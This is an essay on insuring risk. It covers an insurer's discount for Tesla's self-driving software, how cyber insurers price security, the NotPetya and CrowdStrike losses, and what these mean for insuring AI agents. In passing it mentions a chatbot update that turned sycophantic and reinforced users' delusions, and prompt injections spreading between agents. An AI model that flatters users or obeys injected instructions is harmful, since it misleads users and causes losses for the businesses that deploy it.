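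Regulators have also been investigating the software's mistakes. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, announced an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua reposted by the blog 天天值得买 (2026). In six cases, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA had opened a similar investigation a year earlier, after four crashes in poor visibility.

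The 2025 investigation was still open when Lemonade launched its policy. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026) links to a report that Tesla had received a five-week extension in the investigation. NHTSA's counts cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, because people also run red lights and the reports do not include the number of crashes the software prevented. The counts do suggest that FSD's failures are concentrated in particular situations, which a single discount for every mile does not account for.

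### A better test of the price

An insurer could avoid much of this trouble by counting all the claims from each car, regardless of who was driving. If people used the software for easy miles and drove the hard ones themselves, their total crashes would not fall. A crash just after a takeover would count once, and nobody would have to decide whether to attribute it to the human or the software.

Lemonade is well placed to run such a test because it introduced the discount in different states at different times. It already sold car insurance in Colorado and Indiana before it offered the discount there, so it could compare the change in claims among its existing Tesla customers in those states with the change among similar customers in states without the discount. Jin and Vasserman used this method for monitored drivers. The test would also show whether the discount led people to use FSD more,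 which a comparison of software miles with manual miles cannot show. Lemonade would have to leave out new customers, since many probably joined because they already used FSD heavily.

Lemonade's general results do not show whether the discount is priced correctly. The company reported that its car premiums grew by 63% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but a cheap policy can grow quickly even if its price is wrong. Its record loss ratio of 52%, for the last quarter of 2025, covers pets and homes as well as cars, and predates the Tesla policy. *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) gives no claims figures for the policy either. Comparing the cost of claims per car before and after the discount would settle the question.

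### Paying drivers to hand over control

The discount encourages people to let the software do more of the driving, whether or not 50% is the right figure. Lemonade tells customers, "The more you drive with FSD, the less you pay." An insurer has no financial reason to value human control for its own sake. It will reward whatever reduces claims, which may mean giving the software more control.

If the software really halves the risk, shifting miles to it is a good thing. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study made a liability claim once every ten years on average. If a driver with that average risk handed half their miles to the software, they would make a claim about once every 13 years, assuming those miles would have been as risky as the rest if driven manually. The people the driver would otherwise have hit also benefit. Encouraging people to keep driving manually would then mean accepting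 more injuries to preserve human control.

The argument is weaker for a system that relies on a human supervisor. The discount depends on the software being on, and a driver looking at a phone gets the same price per mile as one watching the road. As FSD improves, drivers will see fewer mistakes and may become less attentive, while also getting less practice at driving. People who use the software mainly to save money may be less careful supervisors than the earlier users whose crash records justified the discount. Lemonade would eventually notice an increase in claims and could raise its price, but only after the crashes had happened.

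A better-designed discount might also reward attention. Claims Journal reports that Lemonade's customers can already get separate discounts for safe driving. If the car can detect whether its driver is watching the road, the insurer could reduce or remove the FSD discount when the driver isn't. But drivers might dislike such close monitoring, since many in Jin and Vasserman's study disliked a much simpler device.

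Lemonade's reliance on Tesla is another weakness. Tesla supplies much of the evidence that FSD is safe and the data that determine each customer's bill, but it also competes with Lemonade as an insurer and sells the software, so it has an interest in the software looking safe. Tesla could also change what it shares or stop sharing, and Lemonade would then have no direct way to tell which miles deserved the discount.

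Lemonade can check Tesla's figures against its own claims, but this takes time. Suppose it insures 10,000 Teslas that would each produce a liability claim once every ten years if people drove them, or about 83 claims a month in total. If software that drove every mile cut crashes by 50%, Lemonade should expect about 42 claims a month, and if it cut them by 40%, about 50. Chance alone could easily move a month's total by 10, so Lemonade could not reliably tell from one month's claims which figure was right. Tesla may release another version before Lemonade has learned much about the last one. An insurer that wants to price each new version promptly will therefore have to depend on the manufacturer, which has records from many more cars.

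New versions also create a risk of correlated loss, since a faulty update could affect every car that installs it. Past claims would be of little use in predicting these losses, because the fault would be new. An attentive driver is one of the best protections against such a failure, but the discount may encourage drivers to rely on the software so much that they are not ready when it happens.

The same could happen with the retailer's refund agent. If an insurer found that human reviewers approved more bad refunds than the agent did, it might charge retailers less if they removed the reviewers. This could be the right decision for everyday mistakes. But the reviewers might be the only people able to stop thousands of fraudulent payments after a bad model update, and that benefit would not appear in the claims data until such an update occurred. To price human review properly, the insurer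 would have to estimate how much it would reduce losses from failures that have not yet happened, perhaps by testing how well reviewers catch planted errors.

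## How cyber insurers assess and price security

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and computer failures, such as the cost of restoring systems, lost business, ransoms and compensation for people whose data leaked. It is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents because much of the risk lies in software settings, which a customer can change in minutes. One important setting is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on the user's phone, as well as a password. Like human sign-off on refunds, MFA is a small daily inconvenience that may occasionally prevent a very large loss.

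### Questions that seldom affected the price

US insurers file many of their policies and pricing rules with state regulators, so researchers can see what cyber insurers ask applicants and how they use the answers. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examines both the questions and how insurers use the answers. The questionnaires covered the company's organisation, technical defences, policies and procedures, and legal compliance. Some were long, but they still had gaps, notably about the security of suppliers, through which attackers often get in.

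The answers often had no effect on the premium. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted it for the company's revenue or assets, its industry, the amount of cover and the deductible. Only the more sophisticated policies also adjusted for security. Under the simpler formulas, two hospitals with the same revenue would pay the same premium even if only one of them used MFA. This penalises the more careful hospital, as in the refund example.

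Insurers could instead have used the answers to turn away careless applicants, but competition made that difficult. Woods writes in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that in the market's first two decades, applicants and brokers looked for the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices. Insurers that understood security therefore had little chance to use that knowledge. The motor insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study had a similar problem, because drivers who disliked its monitoring could choose another insurer.

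### The ransomware years

Ransomware made careless customers very expensive for insurers. Criminals originally encrypted a victim's files and demanded payment for the key. Later, they also threatened to publish stolen data, so restoring the files from a backup no longer solved the whole problem.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, reported that the average loss ratio of the 20 largest cyber insurers rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020 (*Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, 2021). Three of them, AIG, CNA and Sompo, spent more on claims and legal defence than they earned in premiums.

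The table combines the NAIC's loss ratios for those two years with later market-wide estimates. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from the insurance broker Aon, as reported in *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023). The 2024 and 2025 figures come from AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, as reported by Reinsurance News. The average premium is the total that US-based insurers charged divided by their number of policies, using NAIC data.

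| Year | Loss ratio | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45% | $682 |
| 2020 | 67% | $685 |
| 2021 | 67% | $1,288 |
| 2022 | 45% | $1,856 |
| 2024 | 49% | $1,621 |
| 2025 | 53% | – |

Cyber insurers raised prices sharply and reduced coverage. According to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), US-based insurers collected 75% more in cyber premiums in 2021 than in 2020, from 7% fewer policies. The NAIC reported that insurers had cut their maximum payout from $10 million to $5 million in some industries and made customers bear more of each loss. Underwriters had also started using software to examine applicants' networks before deciding whether to insure them.

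By 2022, the loss ratio was back to its 2019 level. The table suggests that this was mainly because customers were paying higher premiums, rather than because their security had improved. Multiplying the loss ratio by the average premium gives estimated claims per policy of about $860 for 2021 and $840 for 2022. The estimate is crude, partly because some of each year's premiums pay for cover in the following year, but payouts per policy seem to have barely fallen. Better security may still have stopped payouts from rising further, since attackers were also adapting.

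### Requirements, scans and discounts

Insurers eventually began to agree on minimum security controls, including multi-factor authentication (MFA). Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had done so sooner, they might have spread MFA much earlier and made the ransomware surge less severe.

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers also offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, including MFA, good backups and software that detects attacks on individual computers. That is large by insurance standards, but it may be worth little in cash. Based on the NAIC's 2024 figures, the average US policy providing a first layer of cyber cover cost roughly $2,500, so a 25% discount would save about $630 a year. A large company with a $500,000 premium would save $125,000, which could pay for a good deal of security.

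An insurer that knows a precaution works but applies a standard discount may see no change in its customers' behaviour. In the refund agent example, the retailer's premium was $28,000 with the agent acting alone. A 25% discount would save the retailer $7,000, less than half the cost of human sign-off. Sign-off reduced the expected loss by 90%, so a premium that fully reflected the risk would have made it worthwhile.

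Refusing to insure the retailer unless it uses sign-off would be more effective. The retailer would then turn on sign-off whether or not it bought insurance. Cover and sign-off together would cost $17,800 a year, and if it went without insurance, sign-off would still be worth $15,000 to it. But if another insurer offered cover for $15,400 without asking about sign-off, the retailer could leave sign-off disabled and save $2,400. A requirement like this works only if most insurers impose it, which may be why MFA became an established requirement only after a wave of losses across the whole market.

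Insurers also had to check whether customers met their requirements. Trout and colleagues describe a shift to "active insurance", in which the insurer continuously scans customers' systems for weaknesses that an attacker could reach and alerts them to any it finds. If an employee exposes a vulnerable server to the internet in March, the insurer can warn the company that month instead of discovering the problem at renewal.

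A scan from outside a network can miss security settings inside it, such as whether an administrator needs MFA to move from one server to another. Some insurers have therefore partnered with cloud providers, which can report on a customer's settings directly. Lemonade uses data from Tesla in a similar way, and in both cases the insurer depends on a company that also sells the product it reports on.

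Partial cover also weakens the incentive to improve security. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. If the refund agent's policy covered 28% of the harm, turning on sign-off would reduce even a perfectly accurate premium by about $7,100, compared with $25,200 under full cover.

### Competition returns

Higher prices attracted more competition, and premiums began to fall. The NAIC's 2025 report cites an estimate from the insurance broker Howden that global cyber rates were 22% below their mid-2022 peak. Total US cyber premiums fell for the first time in 2024, by 7%, although the number of reported claims rose by almost 40%.

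Some of the price cuts may have been justified. The NAIC report attributes a 77% fall in the average ransom paid by Aon's US clients in 2024 to better security and negotiation. But by 2025, the loss ratio had risen for two years in a row. An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News pointed out that insurers had raised prices immediately after the earlier ransomware surge, but this time prices were falling while the loss ratio rose.

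The latest loss figures may also be too low. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that claims involving harm to third parties, such as customers whose data leaked, were rising by 30%. These claims take longer to settle than claims for a policyholder's own losses, so an insurer may cut its prices for several years before it knows how much the first year's claims will cost.

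The fall in prices may be ending in the US, where cyber rates were flat in the third quarter of 2026. Worldwide, they fell another 4%, the 13th quarterly decline in a row, according to figures from the broker Marsh reported in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). Underwriters were paying closer attention to ransomware, dependence on suppliers and risks linked to AI.

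Lower prices weaken insurers' influence over security. A 25% discount on a $10,000 premium saves a customer $2,500, but if the premium falls by 22%, the same discount saves only $1,950. Customers who dislike an insurer's demands can also switch to another more easily. Trout and colleagues argue that this competition makes it harder for underwriters to encourage good security and leads to a larger price increase when losses return. They want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to require minimum standards. Reinsurers have some power to do so because they take on about half of all cyber premiums, but they also compete with one another for business.

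### A wrong answer about MFA

In May 2022, a ransomware attack hit International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois. It was apparently the company's second such attack in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). ICS had a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers, one of the largest US insurers.

In its application, ICS had allegedly told Travelers that it used MFA to protect access to its computer systems. According to Browne Jacobson, another law firm, Travelers discovered after the attack that MFA protected only the firewall, which filters traffic into ICS's network, and not its server or other systems. Travelers denied the claim and sued in July to have the policy declared void.

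The two sides settled the following month. They asked the court to treat the policy as "null and void, from its inception", Insurance Journal (2022) reported, and agreed that it would not cover anyone's past, present or future claims. Anyone harmed by a data breach at ICS would therefore also have lost the insurance as a source of compensation. The settlement did not resolve whether ICS had lied or misunderstood the question.

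MFA is often a collection of settings on different systems, so someone who uses it to log in every morning might honestly but mistakenly answer yes when asked whether the whole company uses it. Anthropic could have made the same kind of honest mistake about its test machines' internet access.

The threat of voiding a policy can discourage deliberate lies, provided the insurer checks often enough. Suppose a company can reduce its yearly premium from $10,000 to $7,500 by falsely claiming to use multi-factor authentication, and has a 2% yearly chance of a $300,000 loss. If the insurer investigates every claim and refuses to pay when it finds a lie, lying saves the company $2,500 a year but costs it an average of $6,000. If the insurer investigates only one claim in four, the average cost falls to $1,500 and lying becomes profitable.

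Punishing false answers does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a company that believes its answer has no particular reason to check it. If Travelers had checked ICS's answer before the policy started, it might have prevented the loss. Its later check mainly saved Travelers money. An insurer has less reason to look for errors early if it can avoid paying a claim by finding one later. Deployers of AI agents would be better protected if their insurer had to verify important settings at the start and could void the policy later only for deliberate deception.

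Even accurate answers to a security questionnaire soon become outdated. Trout and colleagues say early cyber policies relied on audits and questionnaires that described security on a single day, while staff, software and attackers' methods kept changing. Continuous scanning helps most with this problem.

### Why insurers learn little from breaches

To price each precaution correctly, an insurer needs to know why breaches happen. The forensic investigators who examine a company's systems after an attack are best placed to tell the insurer. According to Trout and colleagues, the policyholder typically calls a hotline, the insurer activates an approved panel of lawyers, and the lawyers bring in the investigators.

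The lawyers have good reason to keep the findings confidential. In the US, legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications and documents from its opponents in a lawsuit, but sharing them with outsiders can put that protection at risk. A report that the company had failed to use MFA would help its insurer, but also any customers suing the company. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), found that lawyers often advise companies to withhold such findings from their insurers. An insurer may therefore pay for an investigation without learning what went wrong.

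Insurers have also been reluctant to share what they know. Each hoped that its own records would help it set better prices than its competitors, and several major insurers did not form CyberAcuView, a company that analyses their combined data, until 2021. A small insurer with 20 serious claims a year cannot learn much from its own claims about the value of a particular control, especially if half of the files don't identify the cause.

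Requiring a control may be right, but it also makes it harder for the insurer to learn how many claims the control prevents. Once every customer has MFA, for example, the insurer has no customers without it to compare them with.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers of AI agents require a structured forensic report before settling major claims. Companies might accept this more readily if the law prevented their opponents from using the report in court, but people harmed by an agent may need the same evidence to prove their case. One compromise would be to give insurers a short account of which controls were on and which failed, without the investigators' opinions about who was to blame.

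### Paying ransoms

Trout and colleagues cite research arguing that cyber insurance can also lead criminals to attack more. This is a different kind of moral hazard, in which the policy changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract.

Suppose a criminal demands $300,000 from a company that would otherwise need $500,000 to rebuild its systems. If the company has only $100,000 and no insurance, it cannot pay. If it is fully insured, its insurer can save $200,000 by paying the ransom. If the criminal then uses the money to attack other companies and causes $1 million of damage, an insurer that covers only 5% of the victims loses about $50,000. Paying is still cheaper for the insurer, although it leaves other companies worse off.

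Insurers can also reduce ransoms, partly by giving victims access to professional negotiators. According to the NAIC's 2025 report, such negotiators reduce payments by 64% and avoid them altogether in 70% of cases. The report also says that 64% of victims now refuse to pay. These figures do not separate insured victims from uninsured ones, so they do not show whether insurance has increased the total that criminals collect. They do suggest that an insurer's effect on crime depends a good deal on how it handles claims, not just on whether it covers ransoms.

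### Did insurers make their customers safer?

Academic researchers have mostly been sceptical of cyber insurance as a form of governance. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020), concluded that it was a weak one. In a passage Schneier quotes in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, they said insurers focused more on organisational procedures than on technical controls, rarely wrote basic security measures into contracts and offered discounts too small to have much effect. Insurers did pay for outside help after an attack, which may mean they considered it more effective than prevention. Trout and colleagues list Wolff's *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) among several other sceptical works.

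Some of this criticism may be out of date, since Woods and Moore wrote before the worst ransomware losses led insurers to tighten their requirements. Woods later argued that ransomware had created an opportunity for insurers that can price risk accurately and push customers towards better security, but this does not show that insurers have improved security.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, largely because some insurers have much lower loss ratios than others. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers in 2020, the five with the lowest loss ratios averaged 27%, and the five with the highest averaged 101%. That gap of 74 percentage points was up from 53 in 2019. Trout and colleagues take this to mean that careful selection, security requirements and advice to customers reduced claims.

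The widening of the gap in loss ratios from 53 points to 74 does not show that the best insurers protected their customers from the surge any better than the worst did. The average loss ratio rose by half in 2020. If every insurer's claims had risen by half while its premiums stayed the same, the gap would have grown to about 80 points.

Some gap would exist even if all the insurers were equally good. If the loss ratios of 20 identical insurers varied by chance, falling within 20 points of the average about two-thirds of the time, the best five in a given year would typically beat the worst five by almost 50 points.

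The NAIC's tables show a lot of movement in how insurers rank by loss ratio, although skilled insurers should stay near the top from year to year. AXA moved from the worst five in 2020 to the best five in 2024, and Berkshire Hathaway moved from the best five to the worst. The worst five of 2020 had an average loss ratio of 54% in 2024. Only three of the best five of 2020 were still among the 20 largest insurers in 2024, and those three averaged 56%. But Hartford stayed in the best five and CNA in the worst, so skill may well have played some part.

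Lasting differences could also have other causes. An insurer can lower its loss ratio by charging more, even if its customers have just as many breaches, or by choosing safer customers. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that better risk selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios. The best five insurers in 2020 wrote about 9% of US cyber premiums, compared with 33% for the worst five, so the two groups may have served quite different kinds of business.

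Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses that the insurer Allianz Commercial published in 2025. Losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the whole economy. This comparison at least measures losses rather than insurers' profits. But companies that buy insurance may already take security more seriously, and insurers' choice of whom to accept can greatly change the result.

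Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies. Eighty of them are careful and lose an average of $10,000 a year, while the other 20 are careless and lose $60,000, so the overall average is $20,000. The insurer then starts requiring MFA and drops the careless companies, which don't meet the requirement. Over the next four years, attacks get worse and every company's losses rise by 250%. The insured companies now lose an average of $35,000, only 75% more than the insured average four years earlier. This is close to the German result, even though insurance has not made any company safer.

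A fairer test would follow the same companies before and after an insurer imposed a requirement. Cyber policies usually last a year, so if an insurer began requiring MFA in January, companies that renew in January would have to comply six months before those that renew in July. Researchers could compare the two groups' losses during those six months. They would have to include the companies that refused to comply and lost their cover, because leaving them out would make the requirement look more effective than it was. Those companies' losses would not appear in the insurer's claims records, so researchers would need another source, such as the breach reports that some industries must send to regulators.

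## NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage as correlated losses

Cyber insurers use requirements and scans to make individual customers safer. But some of the most expensive computer failures cause correlated losses because they begin at a supplier that many customers share.

When losses are unrelated, an insurer's results become steadier as it grows. The 1,000 refund agents in the earlier example produce an average of 20 claims a year, and the total falls between 16 and 24 in about two-thirds of years. With 100,000 agents, the insurer expects 2,000 claims, and the total falls within about 45 of that just as often. The typical error drops from about 22% of expected claims to about 2%, so a modest loading is enough to pay for a bad year.

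This arithmetic fails when one event causes many of the claims, as the NotPetya cyberattack did in 2017 and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya reached its victims through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax and invoice data to the government. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), attackers had broken into the M.E.Doc developer's systems by mid-April 2017 and hidden back doors in the program's updates. The US drug maker Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for these updates automatically, so following the standard security advice to keep software up to date let the attackers in.

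On June 27, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes. It eventually infected more than 40,000 and disrupted the company's manufacturing, research and sales. The malware demanded a ransom, but most victims had no way to recover their files. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers used an exploit called EternalBlue and links them to the Russian state.

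NotPetya reportedly caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. Insured losses had passed $3 billion by November 2018, with Merck accounting for about $2 billion (Evans, 2018, *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*). Roughly 90% of the insured loss fell on policies that insurers had not designed to cover cyberattacks. Merck's policies mentioned damage to data and software, but they were property policies, which companies buy mainly to cover fires and floods.

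### The dispute over war exclusions

Merck had 26 property policies with combined limits of $1.75 billion, above a $150 million deductible. Most of its insurers refused to pay for its losses from NotPetya. They cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, and their consultants had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible. Many later settled, and by the time of the appeal eight insurers remained, with about $699 million of cover in dispute.

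The insurers argued that "hostile" should include any government action that showed ill will or a desire to cause harm. The Appellate Division rejected this in May 2023. Under New Jersey law, an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The judges held that this exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on an accounting software company and its civilian customers, whoever was behind it.

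Earlier cases had involved losses closely tied to actual fighting. In one, a court applied a similar exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare during the Vietnam War. The flare was part of a military operation, although it was not a weapon.

The trial judge in Merck's case also pointed out that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had left the wording largely unchanged for years. The insurers had some reason to want protection from an attack like NotPetya, though they had not written an exclusion for it. In an earlier case about Agent Orange, a New Jersey court explained that war exclusions exist because insurers base premiums on civilian accidents, which are a poor guide to the dangers of war. Past office fires are also a poor guide to the dangers of malware that can spread to 64 countries.

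The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed to hear a further appeal, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled confidentially first, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The court dismissed the appeals the same month without ruling on the war exclusion (*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2024).

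Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, had a similar dispute with Zurich American over a $100 million claim. Mondelez had lost more than 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. The two companies announced a settlement in October 2022, shortly before the end of the trial (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*), and did not disclose the terms.

### Lloyd's rule on state-backed attacks

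In August 2022, Lloyd's set rules for how the syndicates that write insurance in its market exclude state-backed cyberattacks. It wanted any cover for such attacks to be "controlled and measurable" (Lloyd's, *State backed cyber attack wordings*). Some syndicates complained that the rules put them at a disadvantage because insurers elsewhere did not have to follow them (DAC Beachcroft, *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions*, 2024). Cyber insurers had faced the same problem when they tried to require better security.

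Lloyd's updated the rule in 2024. Lloyd's sorts exclusions into seven types and has banned Type 7 as insufficiently clear. It has also restricted Type 4, which leaves some cover in place for attacks that form part of a war. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber war clauses*, Type 4 does not exclude damage outside the warring states. It could therefore cover a New Jersey company's losses from malware that one country had aimed at another. DAC Beachcroft reports that since January 2025, syndicates have been allowed to sell this cover only through a separate product that names the risk.

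Clearer wording should prevent some disputes like Merck's, and a separate product lets Lloyd's see how much of this risk its market has taken on. But the insurer may still have to show that a state was behind the attack, which Merck and its insurers never agreed on. The exclusion also shifts the cost of the damage to customers without reducing the damage itself.

### The CrowdStrike outage

No government caused the CrowdStrike outage, so even a well-written war exclusion would not have applied. CrowdStrike sells endpoint security software, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack. This software has deep access to the operating system, so a mistake in it can crash the whole computer. In July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world.

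Trout and colleagues put US losses from the CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions of dollars. Insurers seem to have paid only a small part of this. *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, published by Insurance Business, gives a range for the insured loss that starts at several hundred million dollars. If the total was $20 billion and insurers paid $1 billion, insurance covered 5% of the loss, compared with roughly 30% for NotPetya.

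One reason is that businesses have so little cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Cyber policies also commonly pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, so a company that restarted its computers the same morning might have had no claim. A company whose own computers kept working while its supplier's failed would have needed additional cover for supply-chain failures.

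Policy limits also affect how much insurers lose. Merck could claim so much for NotPetya because it had $1.75 billion of property insurance. Some cyber insurers, by contrast, had cut their maximum payout to $5 million after the ransomware losses. Insurers' losses from the CrowdStrike outage were fairly manageable because their customers and uninsured businesses bore most of the cost.

### Why selling more policies does not help

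Suppose a shared failure, such as a faulty update, happens in any given year with probability *q*. The average loss per policy is *A* in a year without one and *B* in a year with one. Customers' other losses are unrelated.

If the insurer sells enough policies, the chance differences between customers cancel out. Its average loss per policy will then be very close to *A* in a normal year and very close to *B* in a failure year. Over many years, the average is *A* + *q*(*B* − *A*). A failure year is above that average by (1 − *q*)(*B* − *A*), and a normal year is below it by *q*(*B* − *A*). The variance is the average of these two distances squared, weighted by how often each kind of year occurs:

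*Variance = q × (1 − q)²(B − A)² + (1 − q) × q²(B − A)² = q(1 − q)(B − A)²*

The result does not depend on the number of policies, so selling more of them cannot reduce the variance below this level. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same limit for insurance of AI agents.

Suppose a shared failure has a 1% chance of happening each year and costs every customer $1 million, while the average loss in a normal year is $10,000. The overall average is then $19,900. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical year differs from the average, and it stays near $98,500.

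In the table, each customer has a 1.99% yearly chance of losing $1 million. In the middle column, the customers' losses are unrelated. In the right-hand column, about half of each customer's risk comes from a failure that hits every customer at once.

| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, unrelated losses | Standard deviation of the average loss, with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
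| 1 | $139,700 | $139,700 |
| 100 | $14,000 | $99,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,400 | $98,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $140 | $98,500 |

An insurer that looked at one customer at a time could not tell the two columns apart, because each customer's risk is the same in both.

With a 40% loading, 10,000 customers would pay about $279 million a year, and claims in a normal year would be about $100 million. A shared failure would cost $10 billion. Ignoring expenses and interest, the insurer would have to save its surplus for 56 years to cover one shared failure, and there is a 43% chance that one would happen before then.

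The insurer could instead ask investors to provide the $10 billion. If they wanted an extra 5% a year for taking the risk, each customer would pay another $50,000, which is two and a half times the expected loss, and few would buy at that price. Capping the payout for a shared failure at $100,000 per customer would reduce the extra charge to $5,000, but a customer that lost $1 million would then bear $900,000 of it. The extra charge is one reason limits tend to be low for risks of this kind.

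Reinsurers can manage the risk of shared software failures better by also covering hurricanes and earthquakes, which have unrelated causes. A $10 billion loss that would ruin a specialist insurer may be affordable for the whole industry. But this works only while the software loss is fairly small compared with everything else the industry covers.

### One model update for many deployers

AI agents depend unusually heavily on a few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. A model provider can change the model on its own computers, so a deployer may get a new version without installing anything, whereas Merck's server had to download the M.E.Doc update.

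In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic. For example, it reinforced some users' delusions. If retailers had built refund agents on that model, the agents might have started giving in to customers who argued. Every retailer's losses could have risen in the same week, even though none had changed a setting.

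An attack could also affect many agents at once. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) that spread from one agent to another. Trout and colleagues say that attacks on weaknesses common to all agents have so far only been demonstrated, and that none has caused a major loss. A single court ruling that expands deployers' liability could have a similar financial effect, because it would make many existing policies more expensive for insurers.

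According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. This is a good defence against an outage, but it is less useful if the first model keeps running and makes bad decisions, because nothing may prompt the switch. Agents often fail this way, producing plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally.

### Different models, similar mistakes

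Spreading customers across several providers helps an insurer only if the providers' models fail at different times and in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same answer.

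| | 71 models on the Helm leaderboard | 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

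Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, or its answer key can be mistaken, so that the best models will all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong. The study also measured what two models answer when both are wrong, but an insurer mainly needs to know how often both are wrong at once.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to how businesses use models. Up to 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Much of this overlap could be reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. Still, an insurer whose customers use three different providers should not assume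 it has three independent risks.

The models in the study are older than those businesses use now. If models have continued to agree more as they have become more accurate, today's models may make more similar mistakes, but that needs testing on current agents doing real tasks.

### Is the risk manageable for now?

Trout and colleagues think the risk of correlated losses from AI is "currently low or manageable through exclusions". Most deployments are still narrow, so one failure is unlikely to spread through an insurer's whole business. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and they fix weaknesses quickly. Insurers that cover AI exclude large outages at model providers and limit each policy to tens of millions of dollars. But Trout and colleagues expect this risk to grow quickly as businesses give agents more important work.

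Their own evidence casts doubt on the first part of this. They report that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent cover. About 90% of NotPetya's insured losses were also silent. An exclusion in a new AI policy doesn't change the older policies that carry most of the risk. They add that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers, so insurers may not know how large their exposure is.

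Exclusions can also be hard to enforce. To show that a loss began with a faulty model rather than a retailer's own instructions, the insurer needs detailed logs of what the agent did. Without them, it could be left, like Merck's insurers, with an exclusion it cannot prove applies.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes that cause less than about $50 billion in losses, such as another CrowdStrike outage, and almost none for larger ones. They argue that governments would have to provide most of the money for those larger losses. For comparison, they put US losses from the 9/11 attacks at roughly $150 billion and from COVID-19 at $20 trillion.

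Ordinary mistakes could add up to a $50 billion loss. For example, one bad update that cost 500,000 businesses $100,000 each would reach that total. That is about three years of the world's cyber insurance premiums, which Trout and colleagues put at $16 billion a year. A $50 billion boundary is therefore plausible only if the wider insurance industry shares the loss, and "limited cover" may still leave most victims with little.

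### When everyone buys the same protection

Insurers may add to the problem by steering their customers towards the same safeguards. Cyber insurers give discounts for endpoint security software, the type of product that failed in the CrowdStrike outage. Trout and colleagues also name CrowdStrike among the firms that insurers use to respond to attacks. This does not show that insurers made the outage worse. Companies had their own good reasons to buy the software, and a discount for a type of product does not require anyone to choose the most popular brand.

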